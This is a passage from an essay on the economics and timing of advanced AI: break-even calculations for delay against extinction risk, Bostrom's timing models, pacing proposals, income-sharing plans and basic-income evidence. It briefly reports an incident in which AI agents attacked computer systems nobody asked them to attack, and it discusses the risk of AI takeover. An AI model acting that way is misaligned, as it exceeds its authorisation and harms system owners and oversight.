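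### Measurements that could settle the question

Several of these disagreements are about measurable facts. The most useful one to measure is the full cost of having AI do a job, including robots and supervision, compared with a worker's wage. If that cost keeps falling across most occupations, Restrepo's ceiling falls too, and the cook's $1 an hour moves towards half a cent. If it levels off because chips or electricity stay scarce, Smith's case for high wages gets stronger.

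The number of AI workers that the world's computers could run is much harder to estimate. Trammell and Korinek put the brain's computing power at about 10^15 operations per second. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million researchers. This capacity has doubled roughly every ten months, and at that rate it would match the world's workforce of about 3.6 billion in around seven years. Restrepo cites estimates of the brain's computing power as high as 10^18 operations per second. At that figure, the same chips could run only about 10,000 researchers, and matching the workforce would take about eight years longer. Measuring how much computing AI uses to do whole jobs would narrow this range considerably.

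The outcome of Korinek and Suh's race depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks and how quickly capital per worker grows. Researchers could track the same tasks from year to year and add new ones as they appear. Who does the new tasks first matters most. If companies give them to people first, as they did with earlier technologies, the historical pattern is continuing. If AI does them from the start, the lump-of-labour reply is no longer very reassuring.

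Wages in the jobs that AI can't do would help test the idea of weak links. If electricians and carers are the bottleneck, their wages should rise quickly as AI makes everything else cheaper. But if displaced office workers crowd into those jobs, wages there should stagnate or fall, even if employment remains high.

The best test of whether people value having a human provide a service is whether they still choose the human when a machine does it equally well for less. Trammell observes that many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber with a driver. Spending on human teachers, therapists and musicians by people who could easily afford either a human or a machine would be more informative than surveys, because survey respondents don't have to pay for the human they say they prefer.

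A better test of Barnett's forecast than growth or unemployment figures is how much of the cook's wage is left after she has paid for housing, energy and food. If that amount keeps rising for ordinary workers while AI takes over more jobs, the forecast will look increasingly doubtful. Growth figures will not help much for decades if Jones and Tonetti are right. The unemployment rate could mislead because comparative advantage is compatible with everyone having a job that pays half a cent an hour.

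## Is it better to arrive sooner?

Suppose that AI will one day be able to do all necessary work. Each year of delay is harmful, because people die of diseases that better science could cure and billions spend much of their lives in jobs they would rather not do. In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". But haste is also harmful if it makes a disaster more likely, and the two harms can be roughly compared.

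### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs the dangers of AI against the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day. If advanced AI would have prevented all of these deaths, an engineer who brought it forward by one hour would save about 7,000 lives, so people who believe this have a much stronger reason to work long hours than the hope of retiring early.

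In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Caution does have victims, but they are hard to see because people who die waiting for a drug usually never learn that it would have saved them, while patients injured by an approved drug can complain. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year of use, so many more people would have died if the vaccines had arrived even a few months later.

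Still, the figure of 170,000 deaths a day overstates the harm of a delay. Nearly five million children under five die each year, mostly of causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat, so better science alone would not save them all. Companies could also keep using specialised AI to develop medicines while holding back more general systems. Slow clinical trials reduce the harm of a delay less than they seem to, because a cure that takes ten years to reach patients would still arrive a year later if AI were delayed by a year.

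### How much safety would pay for a year's delay?

About 60 million people die each year, and about 8 billion are alive. Assume that advanced AI would either prevent every death from the day it arrives or kill everyone, and that only people alive now count. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. The break-even point is

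60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percent

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 3 percent to 2.2 percent.

Delay also prolongs unwanted work. The world's 3.6 billion workers each work roughly 2,000 hours a year, or 7.2 trillion hours in all. To compare those hours with lives, suppose that an hour of work is half as good as an hour of free time, so that each hour worked is equivalent to losing half an hour of waking life. The yearly loss is then 3.6 trillion waking hours. Someone with 40 years to live, awake for 16 hours a day, has about 234,000 waking hours left, so the loss equals about 15 million lives. Adding it to the 60 million deaths raises the break-even point from 0.75 to 0.94 percentage points.

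Each row below the first changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Cut in the chance of extinction that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.75 |
| Hours of work count, at half an hour of life each | 0.94 |
| Hours of work count, at a full hour of life each | 1.14 |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| People whom AI saves gain 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 |
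| The chance of extinction starts at 20 percent | 0.60 |
| 100 billion people not yet born also count | 0.06 |

In the case with a gain of ten years, AI cures diseases but does not affect ageing. The gain is only ten years because most people who die in a given year are old. A high initial risk lowers the break-even point because early AI saves lives only if it goes well.

Ending work adds little to the case for arriving sooner, even though the calculation treats every hour of work as unwanted. If AI would end work but save no lives, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.19 percentage points, or about one in 500, would be enough to justify a year's delay. Few people would accept a one-in-500 chance of death, for themselves and everyone they know, to retire a year earlier. Ending work is also a benefit only if people have another income when their jobs end. The case for hurrying for the sake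 of humanity therefore rests mainly on the lives AI might save.

### Bostrom on safety and speed

Counting people not yet born changes the answer most, and *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) took that idea much further. The paper begins with what looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. An advanced civilisation could spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and support huge numbers of people around its stars. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives, even if all of those people were biological humans.

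Bostrom then argued that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should still put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for one billion, a year's delay would reduce its expected value by about a billionth, whereas an extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce it by a hundredth, ten million times as much. He concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

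This conclusion depends on treating a life that never begins as a loss, and many people don't see it that way. On a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom thought someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and would have good reason to want rapid progress.

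His 2026 paper works out that trade-off for people alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, launching beats never launching when

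(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

Beating "never" is a low bar, because people can also wait. Bostrom's next model lets safety work reduce the danger over time. Let p be the chance of catastrophe today, m₀ the yearly death rate without AI, m₁ the rate after a success, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger. The best waiting time is

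t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the formula gives no delay at all if safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. It gives about eight months if the work removes 10 percent a year, two and a half years at 50 percent, and fifteen months at 90 percent. Slow safety work makes waiting a poor bargain, and very fast safety work soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

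These short waits depend heavily on one simplification. Bostrom sets the death rate at a constant 1 in 40 per year so that the average person lives another 40 years. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most deaths will come later than this because most people alive today are not old. If the rate starts at 0.75 percent and rises slowly as people age, the best wait in the case with 10 percent safety progress is about ten years instead of eight months. So a long delay can be best in this model even if only people alive now count.

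Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, while expecting life after AI to be much better shortens it. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

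He notes that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from haste than those who are young and comfortable. These differences make the surgery comparison awkward, because a heart patient decides for himself, while a handful of companies would be deciding for 8 billion people, many of whom would refuse. Older people do not always favor haste. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

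Bostrom is cautious about what *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* proves. In a preface to an online copy, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best date. He also appears to have written a comment under the paper on LessWrong, saying that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

### What researchers think the risk is

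The more dangerous AI is, the smaller the share of the risk that a year's delay must remove to justify the deaths. In the starting case, that share is about three quarters if the chance of extinction is 1 percent, about 7 percent if the chance is 10 percent, and a little over 2 percent if the chance is 25 percent.

Andreessen puts the danger near zero. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". If he is right, delaying AI would mostly lead to more deaths.

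Many people who work on AI put the risk much higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that the chance was 10 to 20 percent within thirty years. In September 2025 Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Yudkowsky, who once called for haste, now considers extinction the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel calls Yudkowsky's thesis "extremely incorrect".

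These are personal judgements, with no record of earlier superintelligences to check them against. But favouring some delay does not require much confidence in them. Someone who thinks Hubinger and Andreessen are equally likely to be right should put the risk at about 5 percent, and a year's delay would then have to remove about a seventh of that risk to be worthwhile.

People who agree on the size of a risk can also differ widely in how much risk they will accept. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks. That is worrying if such people run AI companies, because they might launch a system that nearly everyone else would rather hold back.

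### Would more time make AI safer?

Delay reduces risk only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too simple to reveal much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

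Larsen and Dean (2026), of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies shift computing power from improving their models to serving customers and doing safety research. They roughly estimate that this could delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put a more durable policy in place. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

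A slower pace could also backfire. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several arguments for speed, including that faster work now might make later progress smoother and that safety research may work best just before dangerous AI arrives. Bostrom adds that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Research could also move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes. They are reasons to design a delay carefully, and some are reasons to wait until a delay would be most useful.

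Humanity can recover from a delay, but not from extinction. A cure that arrives in 2041 instead of 2040 still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. For the people who die in 2040, however, the delay is as final as extinction, so this argument matters most to those who care about later generations. Even someone who cares only about people alive now has a reason to wait, because a company can still launch its system later but may be unable to take back one it has launched. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best policy is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

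Caution may even bring advanced AI sooner. Rao (2026) makes this point in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is ..." which adapts a military saying that careful movements save time because nobody has to repeat them. Rao posted the essay on his newsletter on 13 September, a day after Amodei published his.

An accelerationist could reach this conclusion without worrying about extinction. Suppose that rushing would bring AI forward by one year, but has a 30 percent chance of causing an accident after which governments halt development for five years. The halt would cost a year and a half on average, more than the year gained, so rushing makes AI arrive later on average. Nuclear power is a possible precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until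 2012, although utilities had already been cancelling orders before the accident. The argument works only if people can recover from the accident and a slower pace would have prevented it.

Some of the people who promise abundance now accept part of this case. According to Goertzel, Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, while the Trump White House pushed back. Endorsing the call commits them to little until somebody sets a limit. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" would involve. He describes it as choosing the speed of development, going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions.

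Leicht thinks AI is already moving too fast for those institutions, including the ones that would have to distribute the gains. In Korinek and Suh's example of full automation within five years, wages collapse after about three. If a government started at the outset but took five years to pass a new tax and begin payments, people who live on their wages would have very little for two years. Slower progress would help them if the government used the time to prepare. If it began only once wages had fallen, the gap would last the full five years, however slowly AI had advanced.

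### Rivals who will not wait

Many people who would like a slower pace think competition rules it out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Verdon expects America and China to cheat on any agreed pause, and Mechanize's founders think competition makes full automation inevitable.

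Accelerationists often argue both that delaying AI lets people die and that a company's rivals will carry on if it pauses, but the second argument weakens the first. If one company stops for a year and its competitors carry on, advanced AI arrives at nearly the same date, so the pause causes few extra deaths. It also adds little safety, and it does harm if the competitors are less careful. But the company can't claim both that its pause would change nothing and that it would let 60 million people die. The same reasoning applies to its engineers, whose extra hours bring cures forward very little if another company was about to make the same advance.

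A company that is ahead can slow down without letting anyone overtake it. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he points out that the leading companies are only months apart, and that it may be unclear which one leads. Lifland thinks America's lead over China is also much shorter than the many years he wants, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China's leaders seemed determined to race anyway, he would have America resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

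The danger of losing the race is uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't just stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when power also depends on factories, energy and alliances. He adds that if AI became strong enough to make those irrelevant, there would be little reason to assume that America could still control its own AI.

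Bauschard's last question matters for the whole argument from rivalry, because winning protects a country only if it can control what it has built. If neither side can, whichever comes first will cause the disaster, and both would do better to slow down together. Each would need to know that the other was keeping its word. Bostrom suggests that America and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Inspectors could probably find facilities of that size, since they use as much electricity as a city, but researchers could go on improving algorithms in secret on far fewer chips.

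## Who would receive the income, and would people be free?

Even if AI arrives at a good time and stays under control, somebody will own the machines, and everyone else will need a right to some of what the machines produce. The last two steps in the argument that AI will end the need to work are that there will be enough for everyone and that people will receive it without working. The founders of Mechanize have argued for both in some detail.

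### Mechanize's case for broad sharing

Most families own something, such as a house or a retirement fund. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, expect even small holdings to pay for a comfortable life once AI has made the world far richer. They expect the welfare state to support people who own almost nothing. Developed countries spent less than 10 percent of GDP on pensions, healthcare and other social support early in the twentieth century, and now spend between 15 and 35 percent.

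Barnett and his co-authors do not expect the rich to stop this. They cite research that finds campaign spending has only small effects on voters. They also reason that if the wealthy could work together to abolish progressive income tax, they would have done it long ago.

The argument from property is stronger than it may look. The American economy produces about $32 trillion a year, according to Fortune's *U.S. debt now equals the whole economy* (2026). The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5 percent of household wealth. Suppose output rose tenfold and all of it went to owners in proportion to their wealth. The poorer half would get $8 trillion, or about $59,000 per adult. But much of their wealth is in houses and cars, which would earn less than data centres. They own only about 1 percent of company shares, and if the income were divided by share ownership instead, they would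 get about $24,000 per adult. These are averages, and roughly one household in ten owns nothing or owes more than it owns.

Welfare has grown, but wealth does not produce it automatically. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) shows that average taxes in its member countries, most of them rich, rose from 24.9 percent of GDP in 1965 to 34.1 percent in 2024. Nearly all of that rise came before 2000. Since then the American figure has fallen from 28.3 to 25.6 percent and the Swedish one from 50.0 to 41.4 percent, although both countries have become richer. Tax cuts since 2001 have added more than $10 trillion to America's debt, according to an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reported in Fortune. These cuts show that a country can choose to collect a smaller share of its income in tax as it gets richer, but they do not prove that the rich control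 politics, because ordinary taxpayers shared in them.

### Where $150,000 a year would come from

Barnett and his co-authors say that if output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose in proportion, the United States could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The arithmetic is sound. At 25.6 percent of a $320 trillion economy, federal, state and local taxes would bring in about $82 trillion. The US Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years* (2026) counts 269.8 million adults, so that is about $304,000 per adult. The payments would use half of this revenue, and the other half would still be five times what American governments collect now.

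The assumption that revenue would keep pace with output is doubtful, because governments now collect much of their tax from wages, which the founders expect to collapse. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) reports that the federal government received $3,320 billion from October 2025 to April 2026, of which $2,228 billion, or 67 percent, was income and payroll tax withheld at source, mostly from pay. The office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) puts federal receipts for the whole 2025 fiscal year at $5.2 trillion.

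The table shows what could happen to that $5.2 trillion if output rose tenfold and tax rates stayed as they are.

| What happens to federal taxes | Revenue per adult |
|---|---|
| All of them rise tenfold | $193,000 |
| Withheld taxes disappear and the rest rise tenfold | $63,000 |
| Withheld taxes disappear and the rest rise as fast as capital income | $134,000 |

The last row is higher because owners would receive nearly everything the economy produced. They now get about 47 percent of output in American business outside farming. If they got all of a tenfold larger output, their income would rise about 21-fold. The estimates are rough because some withheld tax comes from pensions and some of the remaining tax falls on imports and the self-employed. But in both of the lower rows, the federal government could not pay $150,000 even if it spent money on nothing else. If wages collapsed when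 output had only doubled, the two amounts would be about $13,000 and $27,000.

Congress could close the gap by taxing capital more heavily, and the rate need not be extreme. Paying every adult $150,000 would take about 13 percent of a $320 trillion economy. Collecting the money would be harder, because corporate income tax brings in only 8.6 percent of American tax revenue and companies can move profits abroad more easily than workers can move. Ireland's GDP jumped in 2015, when multinational companies shifted valuable assets there. Largely because of that jump, Irish tax revenue fell from 27.7 percent of GDP in 2010 to 21.7 percent in 2024. The Irish state still gained a lot of money, but it collected a far smaller share of the added GDP than of the earlier economy.

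So the third step looks plausible, at least for the United States. The fourth depends on whether people who no longer earn wages could get such taxes passed and keep them in place.

### When nobody needs workers

Workers won part of the modern welfare state because others needed them or feared them. Bismarck gave German workers sickness insurance in 1883 largely to draw them away from the socialists. States that wanted to be rich and well armed also had reason to pay for schools and clinics, because healthy, educated people produced more. After full automation, people could no longer strike, and a government competing with other governments might get more from a new data centre than from a new school.

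Capital would also become more powerful. A billionaire who wants a new drug today has to find talented scientists, who are rare and may prefer to work on something else. If AI could do their work, he could run as many copies as he could afford. Talented people without money would lose their main way of catching up. Even with a generous public payment, people's positions might depend on what their families owned when AI took over the work, which is the fear behind the "permanent underclass" meme.

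Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, finds some truth in two opposite views of what would follow. Cynics think that elections, welfare and charity are a "thin veneer" over threats to strike or revolt, so people who lost their jobs would soon lose these too. Optimists, including Mechanize by his account, think that people share willingly once there is plenty. Social spending kept growing even as smaller, more technical armies made revolution less of a threat, which counts against the cynics' view. But he can't find a convincing reason for the trend to continue after a change this large.

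Leicht expects existing institutions to work well for some years out of habit and then decay. Taxpayers support unemployment insurance partly because they can imagine needing it. But a small class of owners who run everything would have less in common with people who had never held a job, and might come to see them as freeloaders. By the time benefits were cut, nobody would have the leverage to restore them. He thinks full automation would be dangerous even for those who lean towards the optimists, because the warning signs would appear too late.

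Pensioners are a good test of this argument. They can't strike, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, largely because they vote in large numbers. This is strong evidence against the cynical view but weaker evidence against Leicht's, because most taxpayers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas an owner of AI companies would not expect to become poor.

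People would still have the vote after full automation, but votes matter only if officials and soldiers respect the result. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not attack the crowd around the parliament, whereas autonomous weapons might carry out such an order.

Some people reply that companies will always need customers, but Leicht answers that the customers could be a small group of owners. If a government taxes an owner $100 and gives it to someone who spends it at the owner's shop, the owner ends up with the same money and fewer goods. Leicht also doubts that giving everyone a share of the world's computing power would help, since people with no other leverage could have it taken from them. The same objection applies to Verdon's hope that everyone will own a personal AI.

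Another reply is that supporting people would become so cheap that nobody would bother to stop. Leicht accepts that AI would make many goods cheaper, but doubts that people could still buy today's standard of living. A coal miner's standard of living from 1900 should cost very little now, but nobody can buy it because houses, safety rules and products have changed. He also argues that even small sums can be cut, as when the United States cut its foreign aid although the amounts were small for so rich a country.

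Leicht himself doubts that technology is heading for full automation. He wants governments to prepare for it anyway.

### Qatar, and people who are not citizens

Barnett and his co-authors compare the future to Qatar, with AIs and robots in the place of migrant workers and humans in the place of citizens. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, and most welfare benefits are open only to citizens, who receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50.

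Qatar does show that a state can support its citizens well from wealth they did not produce by working, but its distribution of power is less encouraging. The emir decides how to share the gas revenue, and in 2024 Qataris voted in a referendum to scrap elections to the national advisory council. Citizens have not stopped working either. Most of those with jobs work for the state, which uses government posts as one way to share the wealth.

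Countries with valuable resources have treated their people very differently. Norway taxes its oil heavily and saves the proceeds in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after it found oil, while much of its population stayed poor. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship, which suggests that the outcome depends a great deal on who holds power when the money starts to arrive.

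The comparison also leaves out the migrants. Qatar's minimum wage is 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, roughly a twentieth of the pension, plus food and lodging. If robots took over Doha's building sites, a Nepali labourer there would lose even that and would have no claim on Qatar's gas. His family would lose the money he sends home, and such payments from workers abroad equal about a quarter of Nepal's GDP.

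Barnett and his co-authors limit their reassurance to "citizens of high-income democracies", which leaves out the nearly 7 billion people who live outside high-income countries. High-income countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, and ten times as much would come to about $300 a year for each person elsewhere. Cheaper goods would let that money buy more, and local owners of land and minerals might do well. But many poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour in industries such as clothing, and full automation would end that way of growing.

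Even in rich countries, citizenship would become far more valuable, and voters might be less willing to grant it. A country that needs nurses and builders has a reason to admit immigrants. If machines did that work, each new citizen would only be another person to share the payment with.

### Would it be freedom?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person free. Philippe Van Parijs defends basic income because he thinks freedom requires the means to do what one might want to do. Philip Pettit thinks people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

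Today a basic income does well by both standards. A cleaner with an extra $1,000 a month can afford more, and she can also leave a bad employer. After full automation, the same payment would still give her the means to live as she liked, but she would depend entirely on whoever paid it. Andreessen's objection that the state would control people on a basic income is strongest here. The danger is smaller if the payment has no conditions and politicians can't easily stop it. A share in a fund that she legally owned would be safer than a payment set in the annual budget, though a determined government could still take it.

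Freedom can also include the chance to change one's place in the world. People who live on equal payments could study, raise children or compete at chess, but they might have no way to become rich or to make a discovery that machines had not already made. Many people never do either now and would not miss the chance, but it would be a real loss for ambitious people.

### What people do with unearned money

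Several experiments have given people money with no work requirement. One of the largest in the United States began with Sam Altman's belief that AI might make some form of basic income necessary. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments through the nonprofit OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on an experiment with 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in two states, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. A random 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent.

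Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients were also 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. For every dollar paid out, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents. Recipients did not find better jobs. Their sense of well-being rose in the first year, then returned to the level of the comparison group.

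Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure, and the researchers can rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week to spend time with his four-year-old son, and Shawn, who took a break from working 72 hours a week and mostly played a video game. Single parents cut their work by 2.8 hours a week, though this result is only suggestive. Vivalt told CBS News that extra leisure is a good outcome if people value it.

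Another set of OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that the recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society.

Three years of payments are weak evidence about a lifetime without wages. Recipients knew the money would stop, so giving up a career would have been risky. Each received $36,000, which is only about $1,000 a year when spread over 35 years of working life. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients saved little and seem to have spent nearly all the money as it came, which weakens this point. The monthly payment of $1,000 was also too little for most of them to live on, and their friends and neighbours still went to work. Most importantly, they could choose whether to have a job, and full automation would remove that choice.

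Other experiments share some of these limits. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. They became more satisfied with their lives and worked slightly more. In the American programme Baby's First Years, 400 poor mothers received $333 a month for six years, and researchers found no effect on their employment. The charity GiveDirectly promised people in some Kenyan villages about $22 a month each for 12 years. After two years, they were not working less overall, though many had moved from wage labour into small businesses of their own.

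Lottery winners offer a better test of lasting wealth. In Sweden, winners of large prizes cut their work only modestly, and their life satisfaction was still higher over a decade later. Given these studies, a secure income would probably not leave most people idle or miserable while jobs still existed.

### Unemployment, retirement and meaning

Research on unemployment is less encouraging. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed. People had far more time to read but borrowed fewer library books, and many men lost track of what they had done all day. The villagers were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income. Later studies that take account of income still find that unemployment makes people markedly less happy. Jahoda came to think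 that jobs meet needs people rarely notice, such as regular hours, company and a shared purpose.

Much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from people thinking they ought to be working. Using German surveys, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied when they officially retired. Their days had hardly changed, but nobody expected them to have a job any more. This supports Mechanize's prediction that attitudes to work could change as attitudes to child labour did. If nobody were expected to work, people might feel no shame about being out of work.

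Income would not replace the structure and company that a job provides. A British study that followed about 70,000 people found that as little as one day of paid work a week brought most of the benefit to mental health. If machines left only a little work, sharing it out might be good for people as well as fair. Clubs, sports and volunteering might also provide structure and company, as they already do for many pensioners.

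*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites Keynes's warning that humanity, once freed from scarcity, would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". It also cites earlier studies finding that jobs that are easier to automate tend to be less satisfying, partly because they are more repetitive. These findings suggest that the first jobs to go would be the ones people would miss least. But the studies use data from 2013, before AI could write or draw well, and full automation would take the satisfying jobs too.

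### Plans for sharing the income

By 2026, politicians, companies and researchers had proposed several ways to share income from AI. The proposals differ mainly in whether people would get a tax-funded payment or a share of the companies.

Some people in the AI industry support taxing AI directly. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies would pay perhaps 3 percent of their revenue to the government to redistribute. That October his company, Anthropic, published a list of options for governments, including taxes on AI use and public investment funds, without committing itself to any of them. Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund to retrain workers and build infrastructure.

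A token tax could pay for retraining but could not replace wages. A 3 percent tax on $1 trillion in annual revenue would raise $30 billion, or about $111 a year for each American adult. To replace wages, a government would have to tax profits and wealth throughout the economy, including those of companies that use AI.

Senator Sanders's plan to put half the stock of the big AI companies into a public fund would give people a share of the companies' growth. If those companies are worth $4 trillion and the fund pays out 4 percent of its value each year, each adult would get about $300 a year. The companies would have to become 500 times as valuable for the fund to pay each adult $150,000 a year, so the fund would have to hold much more than AI shares. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and suggested moving taxes from labour towards capital.

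Alaska has tested a smaller version of this idea. Its oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and Vivalt and colleagues give the 2019 payment as $1,606. The dividend is popular and has survived many changes of government. But in 2016, when oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of it. If one veto can cut a payment to voters that much in a democracy where most adults still earn wages, people who live on such a payment would want stronger legal protection.

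In December 2025 Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for steeply progressive taxes on capital after full automation. They thought countries would have to agree on such taxes, because owners would otherwise move their wealth to wherever taxes were lowest. Such an agreement could also fund transfers to poor countries, which the American plans mostly ignore. But governments have struggled to agree even on a minimum corporate tax.

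O'Neill and colleagues also support a wealth tax and a basic income, and they want people to govern AI together as a commons. They belong to the "post-growth" school of economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing growth and cap their use of resources. Nearly no one else with a plan shares this view. Mechanize's payment needs an economy ten times as large, which a strict cap on energy and materials would probably rule out. O'Neill and colleagues' plan would have to rely more on dividing existing wealth, which owners are likely to resist more than a tax on new gains.

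Leicht thinks a good plan would have to last, reach beyond one country and keep most people able to contribute something of value. He thinks no existing proposal comes close to this.

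## Has faster progress reduced work so far?

The plans for sharing income from AI are mostly untried, but rich countries have a century of experience that tests a simpler hope, that people will work less as machines help them produce more. John Maynard Keynes stated the best-known version of that hope and made numerical predictions.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930), published early in the Depression, predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. Barring major wars and major population growth, people would by then have ended the struggle for subsistence, or come close. Keynes thought most people would still want a little work out of habit, so he proposed sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He also described "technological unemployment",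 which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and expected it to be temporary.

Keynes also made an early version of the case for working hard now. For at least another century, he wrote, people would have to keep honouring avarice, because it would lead them "out of the tunnel of economic necessity into daylight". But he mocked those who put off enjoyment forever, retelling a scene from Lewis Carroll in which a professor persuades a tailor who has come to collect a debt to wait a year for twice the money. The tailor will never be paid, because he will find the same offer just as attractive next year. Someone who gives up this decade to be free in the next could make the same mistake.

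The income forecast came true early. Output per person is now nearly five times its 1930 level in Britain and more than seven times in the United States, even though there was a world war and the American population nearly tripled.

Hours fell much less than Keynes expected. He was extending a real trend, since the average full-time week in America had dropped from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. But another drop of the same size would have brought it only to 25. The table shows average annual hours per worker, rounded to the nearest hundred. The first two columns are based on estimates by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, and the last is based on OECD figures.

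| | 1870 | 1929 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
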